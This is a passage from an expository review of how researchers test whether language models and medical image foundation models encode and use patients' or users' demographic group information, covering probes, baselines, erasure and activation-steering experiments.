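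This is the main argument for keeping probes simple. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking the extra layer to ten units, using fewer training sentences or penalising large weights could each raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy, though not at every setting. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not do so consistently. But a simple probe can miss group information if the model stores it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked for this in OLMo and found that adding a layer to the probe brought no significant improvement.

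*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. The objection is fair, and it means that selectivity compares two rather different problems. This matters less if researchers design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for a probe that might have relied on an activation's position in a chain of reasoning, by giving all activations at the same position the same random label. For a demographic probe, researchers could assign a random label to each name or each template. Testing only on names absent from training also protects against memorisation, because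 a memorised label doesn't help with a new name.

Researchers train a second classifier on only the words of the prompt to test whether the text alone reveals the group, which control tasks don't show. The simplest version, a bag of words, uses only word counts. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied this check to well-known probes by Chen and colleagues, which predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes' accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98, and a classifier that used only words and short phrases reached 0.92 to 0.98.

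Garg therefore proposes to report how much of the available room a probe has covered:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the score from the words alone, and the ceiling is the best score the full input allows. With a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.96 has covered only a fifth of the distance between them. Chen and colleagues used conversations role-played to reveal the user's attributes, so the floor was almost at the ceiling. Garg concludes that these probe scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users.

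Surface words are less useful when a classifier is tested on a new source of text. Garg's word classifier fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested on conversations from Llama-2-Chat. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*, a study from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, combines this kind of test with a word baseline. Its 903 synthetic prompts ask for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes fields, and all of them mention demographic information. This information is administrative background in some prompts and subtly bears on the decision in others. The probes predict which of these two roles the information plays, not which group the prompt mentions.

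On prompts from a different generator, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for a bag of words and 0.71 to 0.72 for off-the-shelf sentence embeddings. On Garg's scale, with a perfect score as the ceiling, the probes closed $(0.93-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or about 61%, of the gap between the bag of words and the ceiling. This is fairly good evidence that the Llama and Qwen models in the study represent the distinction between harmless and loaded mentions and don't merely pass on telltale words. However, language models wrote all the prompts, and people might make that distinction differently.

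### Why probes do worse on real conversations

Most of these studies use invented texts that contain a clear cue. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, instead used 34,532 real chatbot conversations from people who had reported their own demographics. They trained probes on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and kept each participant's conversations in the same data split so that no probe was tested on a person it had trained on.

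The probes usually did slightly better than guessing in some of the later layers. Their best F1 scores were around 40 out of 100 when choosing among all groups and around 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Asking a model directly worked little better. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

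A low score could mean that the model does not encode the group, or that most of the texts contain no clue to it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* works out how much missing clues cost. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of texts contains a clear cue, the rest contain none, and the probe handles the clear ones perfectly. AUROC concerns random pairs of texts, one from each group, and the probe ranks a pair correctly if at least one of the two has a cue. If neither does, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^2$, the order is a coin toss. So

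$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2.$$

With cues in 30% of texts, this gives a maximum AUROC of 0.755 for any probe. The six models tested in the paper came fairly close to this limit, at 0.67 to 0.73, and had a perfect AUROC when every text contained a cue. A model may therefore score 0.70 in an audit even if it encodes gender as clearly as possible. If cues are rarer and the sample is small, a result close to chance shows only that the audit lacked statistical power.

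Real conversations also contain proxies, features that correlate with the group without being the group label. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that women talked more about travel and cooking, and younger users more about looking for a job. A probe can use these topics to predict the group. Topics can also affect the model's answers directly. Conversations about job searches led to lower salary recommendations, which helps explain why younger users received slightly lower ones. That gap could arise even if the model did not represent anyone's age. The group differences were small, at most $571 in recommended salary, while individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000.

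### Available information and used information

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information about group membership is available in the activations. Training adjusts the probe to extract whatever predicts the group, whether or not the model's later layers use it. The information may have no effect on the model's decisions, as in the first version of the invented hiring model.

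Robbani found something similar in Mistral-7B, whose activations contained better information about groups than its answers reflected. Robbani asked the model to predict how groups such as Asian Hindus or young Democrats answer survey questions. A probe on a single attention head came 21% to 31% closer to the groups' real answers than the model's own predictions did. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt with another changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

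To show that a model uses group information when it answers, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered the activations along their probes' directions, and *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) altered neurons that respond strongly to racial cues.

### Does a name stand for a group?

Every probe takes its labels from some cue, and researchers tend to treat the cues as interchangeable. A study with Black-sounding names and a study with African American English both end up as studies of "race". Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested whether that is justified. ("Probing" in their title means putting cues into prompts and comparing the answers. They did not train classifiers on activations.)

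The researchers gave three models thousands of questions about health, salaries and the law, with four kinds of cue to the user's race: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation by a real user, or an explicit statement. For each question, they measured how far the cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. If two cues signal the same thing, they should shift the answers to the same questions in the same direction, so the two sets of changes should correlate.

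The kind of cue used to signal race affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Changes in the answers for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, whereas changes for the same group under different kinds of cue had an average correlation of 0.66. For Black users, changes due to names from different lists correlated at about 0.99, even though the lists hardly overlapped. Names and explicit statements correlated at about 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated at about 0.7 with the other kinds of cue, and dialect at 0.49. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues made the answers to identical questions more favourable to Black users than to White users, and others made them less favourable.

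The 0.98 probably overstates how similarly the models treat the groups. Adding a note with any name changes the prompt's format, and this affects both groups equally. A neutral cue would separate this effect from the name's. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) signal identity through cultural characteristics because, they note, names are only weakly associated with many groups. *ImplicitBBQ* also includes a version of each prompt in which an irrelevant detail, such as owning a blue pen, replaces the cue.

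Cues disagree partly because models recognise some far better than others. Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B to name the user's race. It identified Black users in 99.4% of cases when the prompt stated their race, 14.8% when the question was in African American English, 5% to 12% from names, and under 2% from earlier conversations. When it did not identify them as Black, it nearly always answered "White".

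This seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.984 that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report for race from last names. The studies use different models, name lists and measures. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every White name scored 0.1 and every Black name 0.2, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a cut-off at 0.5 would label everyone White. A name can shift the activations consistently, but by too little to change the model's output about the user.

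Cues also introduce differences unrelated to race. Adding an earlier conversation raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, while African American English lowered it by about two thirds of a grade. Reading level affected the answers independently of race. A probe that compares dialect with standard English could pick up this difference in reading level, and so could one trained on groups that differ in how formally they write.

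Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues, choosing ones that real users produce, and controlling for the other information each cue carries. Probes can be tested similarly by training them on one kind of cue and evaluating them on the others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this by training on stated groups and evaluating on names and jobs, but they did not include dialect, the cue whose effects differed most from the rest.

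## Group differences in the features of medical image models

Researchers testing a medical image model can usually get each patient's age and sex, and sometimes self-reported race, from hospital records. The records also contain diagnoses, so researchers can count how many sick patients the model misses in each group. With a language model, researchers instead have to signal a user's group through a name, a dialect or a statement, and the results depend on which they choose.

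Developers also often keep medical foundation models frozen and train only a classifier on their embeddings, which medical papers usually call features. This takes much less training data. In one case, 45 chest X-rays were enough to train a tuberculosis classifier with an AUROC of 0.95. Any group difference in a frozen model's features reaches every classifier trained on them.

### Comparing distributions of features

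Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied the model behind that classifier in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. The model's developers trained it first on ordinary photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, to separate abnormal X-rays from normal ones. Outsiders can send it images and receive features, but they can't change its weights. Glocker and colleagues compared it with DenseNet-121, an older kind of image network, trained on the CheXpert collection to detect disease. They ran both models on the same CheXpert test images.

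Glocker and colleagues simplified the features with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the features of different images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. In a model trained to detect disease, the first few of these directions, called components, mostly separate sick patients from healthy ones. The researchers checked whether they also separate men from women, or one racial group from another.

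For each component they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F_A(x)$ is the share of group A that lies at or below the value $x$, the test measures

$$D = \max_x \left| F_A(x) - F_B(x) \right|.$$

If 60% of women and 45% of men lie below some value, and no other value gives a larger difference, then $D$ is 0.15.

The sample was 3,000 patients, 1,000 each from the Asian, Black and White groups. Twelve tests compared each pair of racial groups, and men with women, on three components. Ten were significant for the foundation model and four for the CheXpert model. Men and women differed significantly on all three components in the foundation model and on none in the CheXpert model.

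These counts don't show how large the differences are. With 1,000 patients per group, a $D$ of about 0.06 is already significant before correction for multiple testing. The two models also differ in more than their breadth of training. The CheXpert model was trained on images from the same hospital, and all its weights could be adapted to the disease labels. Its first four components account for 53% of the variation in its features, compared with 37% for the foundation model, so the foundation model's features probably contain more information that is irrelevant to disease. The study is good evidence that this foundation model encodes sex and race in the components that capture disease, but it doesn't establish why. Glocker and colleagues note that over 700,000 of the pretraining X-rays came from India, which may contribute to the racial differences, but they had too little information about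 the data to check.

They then trained three classifiers on the frozen features and tested them on images resampled to even out race, age and disease rates. Each classifier used one cut-off for all patients, set to flag 20% of those without the condition. They measured performance with Youden's $J$, which is the share of patients with the condition who were flagged minus the share of patients without it who were flagged.

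All three classifiers did worse than the CheXpert model, and their results varied more between groups. For women, $J$ on the label "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% below the classifier's average over all groups. For Black patients, $J$ on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 10.7% to 11.6% below average. The simplest classifier detected 62% of effusions in Black patients and 73% in White patients. The gap was smaller for the CheXpert model, which detected 72% in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

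### A probe against three radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied CheXzero, a version of CLIP trained further on chest X-rays and their written reports. The X-rays came from MIMIC, a collection from a Boston hospital. CheXzero learned without disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, it compares the X-ray's embedding with those of two sentences, one stating that the patient has pneumonia and one stating that the patient does not.

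To test whether the model's features encode demographic attributes, Yang and colleagues selected 480 MIMIC X-rays with equal numbers from each sex, age group and racial group. They trained a linear probe on the frozen model's features. They also asked three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, to judge the same attributes from the images alone. The probe's AUROC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race.

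The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, which had learned from labelled examples. The radiologists had no practice at the task and had to pick a single answer for each image, which tends to lower an AUROC. Still, their near-failure to identify race shows that the features contain information that an expert doesn't normally see.

The errors also differed by group. Yang and colleagues define underdiagnosis as a model declaring a sick patient healthy. In MIMIC, this was more common for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients, and even more common for some combinations of groups, such as Black women. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points. In a Spanish collection, 31 of 48 findings had a gap of more than 5 points between the sexes, and 45 had a gap of more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some of these findings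 were rare, including multiple nodules (102 cases), which had the largest gap between the sexes, at 24.1 points.

On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero matched or beat radiologists at detecting three conditions, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but its performance varied much more between groups than theirs did. The comparison of White men with Black women needs caution because Black patients account for only about 5% of CheXpert images, so it probably includes a few dozen Black women at most. The reported $p$-value of about $10^{-206}$ can't be taken literally with so small a sample.

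It is also unclear whether the foundation model had larger group gaps than a conventional classifier. One with a similar AUROC had larger gaps than CheXzero on MIMIC but generally smaller gaps on the other four datasets.

### Encoding and error gaps can have separate causes

Both studies found group information and unequal errors across groups in the same model, and both suggest that the group information may explain the errors. This is plausible because a classifier trained on such features could use a patient's group as a shortcut to the diagnosis. But the unequal errors could also have other causes, such as poorer images or too few examples of one group.

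Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and linear use separately on 230,697 MIMIC images. To measure linear use, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear model could predict from each of 24 patient attributes in turn, retrained the disease classifier and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

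| Attribute | AUROC of the probe for it | Average fall in disease AUROC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to decode from the model's features than sex or race, but the classifiers depended on it far more. The best predictor of how much a classifier depended on an attribute was how strongly the attribute and the finding occur together in patients, which explained about half of the variation. How strongly the model encoded the attribute explained very little beyond that.

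Removing race also barely changed the racial gaps. On average over six models, the difference in AUROC between the best and worst of four racial groups fell from 0.071 to 0.070. For CheXzero, the model that Yang and colleagues studied, removing race lowered AUROC by 0.0013, while the racial gap was 0.059.

This is fairly strong evidence against the simple explanation that a linear classifier performs worse for some groups because it uses information about race. It doesn't rule out that explanation for more flexible classifiers, since a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91 after the removal. The gaps are also partly noise, because the best and worst of four groups will differ by chance, especially when some groups are small. Averaged over findings and models, the groups' AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

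Some frozen models show no clear gap. *A4-MR* (2026), which introduces a model for MRI scans, reports an AUROC for Alzheimer's disease of 0.870 for women and 0.892 for men, and finds no significant difference by sex or age group. In *From Embeddings to Accuracy*, the performance of classifiers trained on X-ray features from a model called MedImageInsight differed by at most 1.8% between the sexes, though results for single conditions such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) varied more with age. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* did find gaps, but they were nearly the same for every model tested. This suggests that the gaps come from the eye images or the patients, because gaps caused by the models' features should have varied between models.

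### Disease rates, age and anatomy

Patient groups differ in ways that affect both the features and the diagnoses. In CheXpert, Black patients average 56 years old and White patients 64, and the two groups have different diseases. A classifier trained on such data could learn to predict disease more often in one group. The supplementary results of Glocker and colleagues fit this explanation well. The table shows results for their simplest classifier on the foundation model's features, with White patients first and Black patients second.

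| Condition | Share of training X-rays with it | False alarms | True cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 41% / 33% | 21% / 17% | 73% / 62% |
| Enlarged heart | 12% / 20% | 17% / 25% | 61% / 69% |
| Pneumothorax | 10% / 6% | 22% / 16% | 67% / 69% |

In all three rows, the group with the higher disease rate in the training data has more false alarms. In the first two, the classifier also detects more of that group's true cases. Disease rates were equal across groups in the test images, so the classifier seems to have applied the training rates, raising or lowering its scores for a whole group. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in CheXzero, where groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis.

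Erasure, which removes the feature directions that a linear classifier can use to predict an attribute, gives more direct evidence. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased age, sex and race together from the CheXpert features of two foundation models, then retrained small neural networks to diagnose disease. In BiomedCLIP, erasure cut the gap in underdiagnosis rates between patients under 40 and those aged 60 to 80 from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4, with the younger group still underdiagnosed more often. In RAD-DINO, a model specialised in X-rays, the same gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. However, the BiomedCLIP rate for patients over 80 went from 2.7 points below that of the 60–80 group to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients in BiomedCLIP roughly halved, but the change was too uncertain to rely on.

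This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who removed age together with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat and found that the age gaps did not generally narrow. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues compared each group's AUROC. If a classifier lowers every young patient's score by the same amount, more young patients who are sick fall below the cut-off, but the group's AUROC stays the same, so an audit of AUROC alone would miss this kind of harm.

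Some measures make differences in disease rates look like bias. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay et al., 2025) studied an ordinary CheXpert classifier. Sex, age and race could be predicted from its features with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.77. The paper compared groups by the area under the precision-recall curve. For random guessing, this area equals the disease rate, so it tends to be higher in groups where the disease is more common. The gap between groups was 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. Disease rates in the data hardly differ by sex but do differ by age and race. For example, 18.3% of images of Black patients show an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of images of White patients. Some of the racial gap would therefore appear even if the classifier worked equally well for every group.

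Mottez and colleagues also checked whether radiologists disagree more about patients in some groups, which would make those groups' labels less reliable. They found similar disagreement rates for White (9.6%) and Asian (8.7%) patients but gave no figure for Black patients.

Researchers can resample the test images to equalise ages and disease rates across groups. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) introduced the resampling that Glocker and colleagues used, and found that it removed only part of the disparities. Resampling also can't remove anatomical differences between groups. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* found that both the anatomy of the retina and the models' features differ between age groups, even when only Asian women are compared. A model that represents the retina accurately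 will therefore encode age to some extent.

### Separating a shortcut from shared biology

The effect of erasing age from a model's features is hard to interpret when ageing and disease change the same anatomy. Glaucoma damages the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and ageing changes the optic disc too. If erasing age makes a glaucoma classifier worse, the classifier may have been using age as a shortcut, flagging old-looking eyes because glaucoma is more common in old people. Or glaucoma and ageing may look alike in the features, so that erasing age also erased signs of the disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) calls the second case an overlap and proposes a test to distinguish the two.

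Sharma first applies ordinary erasure, which removes the age and sex directions from every patient's features. The age direction is the average of the features for patients aged 60 and over minus the average for younger patients, and the sex direction is defined similarly. Sharma then retrains a linear disease classifier and measures how much AUROC falls.

The next step pairs each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age, so that age and sex no longer help to predict the disease. If the classifier had used age and sex as a shortcut, erasing them should no longer reduce its performance. Erasing them should still reduce performance if the features for disease overlap with those for age and sex, because that overlap is in the images themselves.

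However, removing any two directions can do some harm. For a null comparison, Sharma randomly reassigns the ages and sexes among the matched patients, computes new directions from these false labels and erases those instead. The result is

$$\text{excess cost} = \text{cost of erasing real age and sex} - \text{average cost of erasing shuffled age and sex},$$

averaged over 20 different random pairings.

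In an early layer of one X-ray model, erasing age and sex information lowered the AUROC for detecting an enlarged heart by 0.023 among patients matched on age. Erasing shuffled labels, the null comparison, lowered it by 0.024, so the first drop is not evidence that demographic and disease information overlap in that layer.

Sharma applied the test to six models, in 12 combinations of model, dataset and disease. Each range below covers the three models in its row.

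| Disease and dataset | Cost, all patients | Excess cost, matched on age | Excess cost, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | too few pairs |
| Enlarged heart, NIH X-rays | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Pleural effusion, NIH X-rays | 0.013 to 0.022 | within 0.001 of zero | within 0.001 of zero |

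Erasure reduced performance in all 12 cases. In four of them, matching pairs on age alone left a consistent excess that would have looked like an overlap, but it disappeared when the pairs were also matched on sex. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain the losses in all 12 cases.

To check that the test could find an overlap, Sharma created one by shifting the features of sick patients along the age direction. For an enlarged heart, a small shift gave an excess performance drop of 0.010 and a larger one gave 0.024. But the test can miss overlaps. In eye images, one artificial overlap gave a drop of 0.125 among all patients but an excess of only 0.007 after matching, because the classifier recovered most of the lost signal from related directions. An artificial shortcut also produced false excesses of up to 0.005, so Sharma treats anything below that as undetectable. A shortcut convincingly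 explains the large drops in PAPILA. In ODIR-5K, one model's entire drop was 0.008, and an overlap could account for much of it without being detected.

These shortcuts also come partly from the data used to train the classifier. PAPILA's healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients, so almost any classifier trained on it could use age to help predict glaucoma. The amount of age information a foundation model encoded was a poor predictor of its performance loss. On PAPILA, the general-purpose model DINOv2 encoded less age information than the retinal model RETFound but had the largest performance loss, 0.090 against 0.057.

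Glocker and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a foundation model's weights might override its biases, but fine-tuning can also strengthen them. When Sharma fine-tuned part of RETFound on PAPILA, the AUROC stayed about the same, but the correlation between age and glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On the larger ODIR-5K dataset, where age is only weakly linked to glaucoma, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation only from 0.11 to 0.15.

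### Thirteen detectors on the same features

A different safeguard is to run many tests and see whether they agree. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detection methods on features from CheXpert and MIMIC. The methods include probes, clustering, tests of single dimensions and comparisons of error rates between groups. Each method gives a yes or no, and the result is the number of yeses.

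Across seven models on CheXpert, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods flagged differences by sex, and 6 or 7 flagged differences by age and race. Across four models on MIMIC, 5 or 6 flagged differences by sex, and 5 flagged differences by age and race. But three of the methods also flagged a group difference every time in artificial data that had none. Without those three, the counts fall to 3 to 5 out of 10 on CheXpert and 2 or 3 out of 10 on MIMIC.

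Cajas and colleagues repeated the tests on patients who share a diagnosis, to see whether the group signal only reflected differences in disease. Averaged over five diagnoses and three models, 6.6 of the 13 methods still flagged sex on CheXpert, 6.3 flagged race on CheXpert, and 7.0 flagged sex on MIMIC. Without the three unreliable methods, these averages fall to 3.6, 3.3 and 4.0 out of 10. A separate breakdown in the same paper gives lower counts for sex on CheXpert, between 1 and 5 out of 13. The count of 1 is for patients with no finding, and it comes from one of the unreliable methods. On MIMIC, three reliable methods still flagged sex among patients with no finding.

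The counts also don't show how strong each signal is. The probes in this study never flagged race, which Cajas and colleagues take as a sign that the models encode it in a form that linear probes can't easily read. But Askari and Golnari used a linear probe to predict race from the CheXpert features of RAD-DINO, one of the seven models, with an AUROC of 0.78. A likelier explanation is the fixed cut-off for a yes, which probably also explains why age and race have the same pattern of yeses and noes in every model.

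The repeated tests make it unlikely that differences in diagnosis fully explain why these models encode sex and race. But patients with the same diagnosis can still differ in age, anatomy and how ill they are, and matching on diagnosis does not control for these differences.

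## Does the model use what it encodes? Experiments that change activations

Probes can't show whether a model uses the group information in its activations. Researchers have four main ways to test this, all of which change the activations while the model runs.

### Adding, removing and suppressing

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Researchers often take the direction from matched pairs, which are inputs that differ only in a cue such as a name. Suppose there are $N$ pairs of loan applications, and let $h_{i,B}^{l}$ and $h_{i,W}^{l}$ be the activations at layer $l$ for the versions of application $i$ with a Black-associated and a White-associated name. The mean-difference vector is

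$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{i,B}^{l} - h_{i,W}^{l}\big).$$

Averaging the differences keeps what differs consistently between the two versions, and the rest tends to cancel out. In a small example with three pairs, the Black-name versions have activations $(5,2)$, $(4,7)$ and $(6,3)$, and the White-name versions have $(4,2)$, $(3,6)$ and $(5,4)$. The differences are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so their average is $\mu = (1,0)$.

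Activations are much longer in some layers than in others, so the length of $\mu$ can mislead. The normalised length divides it by the typical length of an activation at that layer:

$$\rho^l = \frac{\lVert \mu^l \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \bar h_B^{l} \rVert + \lVert \bar h_W^{l} \rVert\big)},$$

where $\bar h_B^l$ and $\bar h_W^l$ are the two groups' average activations. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.17. Steering then replaces an activation $h^l$ with

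$$\tilde h^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l.$$

Here $d$ is 1 to push towards the Black average or −1 to push towards the White average, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 3$, the White-name activation $(4,2)$ becomes $(7,2)$. Its first number is now higher than in any real Black-name version, so a strong push can create activations that no real application produces.

Erasure removes a direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, then

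$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $v = (1,0)$, the activation $(4,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$. With $\alpha = 5$ it becomes $(-16,2)$, so the edit pushes the activation far in the opposite direction instead of just removing its component along $v$.

Neuron suppression changes smaller parts of the model. Each of the thousands of neurons in a feedforward block adds its own fixed vector $v_j$ to the activation, multiplied by a number $a_j$ that depends on the input. Researchers can set $a_j$ to zero, or make it negative so that the neuron subtracts what it would normally add. A fourth method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

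The results depend heavily on how strongly the activations are changed. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a Llama model predicted the votes of 200 people in a US election survey. Without steering, it predicted that 58% would vote Democratic. The researchers then added a direction of length 1 that pointed from White voters towards Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. At strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the Democratic share rose to 65%, 73%, 99% and 100%, and the answers became less fluent at the higher strengths. Someone who tested only a strength of 8 might have concluded that race alone determines this model's predictions.

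### Equal mortgage decisions from different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England tested whether a model can make equal decisions while still encoding group information that could change them. They wrote 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and US county, and differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B, a 48-layer Google model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They allowed it only two answers, "A" for approve and "B" for deny.

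The model approved applicants with high credit scores more often, so it was responding to information relevant to a loan. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with the model approving just the White-name version in 12 and just the Black-name version in 10. If a coin toss had decided each of the 22, a split at least this uneven would occur 83% of the time.

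The activations did differ. At the last token, the length of the mean-difference vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a demographic signal and then suppresses it just before answering.

These lengths are weak evidence for that conclusion. Every layer of a transformer adds to the activation, so activations generally get longer from layer to layer, and differences between them tend to grow too. The mean-difference vector was about 1% of the length of an individual activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it had not grown relative to the activation. The fall to 8 may also be a change of scale, since transformers usually rescale their activations just before the output. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was close to 1 throughout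 but dipped in the last layer. If that layer had removed the difference, the similarity should have risen.

The steering experiments provide stronger evidence. Tripathy and Buckmann used 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names. When they added the mean-difference vector at a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24, the model denied almost all of the 32 applicants with White names it had previously approved. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

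They then took the vectors from layers 40 to 46, where steering did not work, and added them at layer 24, where it did. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They take this as evidence that the difference in the late layers is a usable signal rather than leftover noise.

Two other models also approved both groups at similar rates and had a growing difference in their activations, but they responded differently to steering. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering mostly changed decisions about applicants with Black names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma, and it worked best in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering had no reliable effect. At the layers where it had any influence, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 0.5, which suggests that steering disrupted the model's ability to answer at all.

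### How hard each vector pushed

Steering adds a vector of length $\alpha \lVert \mu \rVert$, so at the same strength $\alpha$, a longer $\mu$ changes the activations more. In Gemma, $\mu$ is about 1% as long as an activation, so a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40% as long as the activation, which is forty times the average difference that changing the name makes.

Length also complicates the comparison with placebo vectors, which Tripathy and Buckmann calculated from pairs in which both names were White or both were Black. The placebo vectors were much shorter than the race vector and reversed far fewer approvals. Their shortness is good evidence that names from different groups differ in a consistent direction, while names within a group mostly don't. But if a placebo vector is a tenth as long as the race vector, it changes the activations only a tenth as much, so its weaker effect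 could be due to its length rather than its direction. A fair test would scale the placebo vector to the length of the race vector, but Tripathy and Buckmann don't report doing this.

The comparison between layers has the same problem. Suppose the layer 24 vector has length 100 and the layer 46 vector has length 1,200. At a strength of 40, the first adds a vector of length 4,000, while the second adds one of length 12,000 at a strength of only 10. The layer 46 vector could therefore reverse more decisions without carrying a better signal. Adding a random vector of the same length at layer 24 would help show whether the effect comes from the vector's length or its signal.

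The vector's length can't fully explain the denials, though, at least in Gemma. The vectors $\mu$ and $-\mu$ are equally long, yet pushing White approvals towards the Black average produced many more denials than pushing Black approvals towards the White average. If any strong disturbance made the model deny loans, both pushes should have produced similar numbers of denials, so the direction matters.

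The sample of 32 approvals is enough to establish an effect this big. If all 32 decisions change, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate starts at about 89%. The sample is too small for fine comparisons between layers or vectors, since one application shifts the rate by about three percentage points. All the applications also used the same prompt.

### Is the effect really one-sided?

Tripathy and Buckmann describe the bias as asymmetric because only one of their four experiments had a large effect. However, a model that used race symmetrically could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model approves any applicant who scores above zero, and approved applicants score 2 while denied applicants score −6. Suppose also that steering towards the Black average lowers every score by 3 and steering towards the White average raises every score by 3. The only decisions that change are those for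 approved applicants steered towards the Black average, whose scores fall to −1.

| Applicant | Direction of push | Score before | Score after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Towards Black average | 2 | −1 | Denied |
| Black name, approved | Towards White average | 2 | 5 | Approved |
| White name, denied | Towards Black average | −6 | −9 | Denied |
| Black name, denied | Towards White average | −6 | −3 | Denied |

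The push raises every score by the same amount, but only the first decision changes. The second applicant was already approved, and a higher score can't undo that. The fourth starts too far below the cut-off to reach it. Gemma denied nearly three quarters of the applications, and many of those may have been far from approval.

A better test of asymmetry would compare changes in the model's score for "approve" over "deny" instead of counting reversed decisions. Without that test, the safer conclusion is that shifting activations towards Black names lowers approvals in Gemma. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite result, which suggests that the effect depends on the model and is not general to language models.

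### A control with equal strength

Erasure experiments on film recommendations included the kind of control that the mortgage study lacked. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote matched conversations in which a user either made neutral remarks or hinted at a race, gender or age, for example by celebrating Kwanzaa or asking about playground games. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while hints that the user was White changed none.

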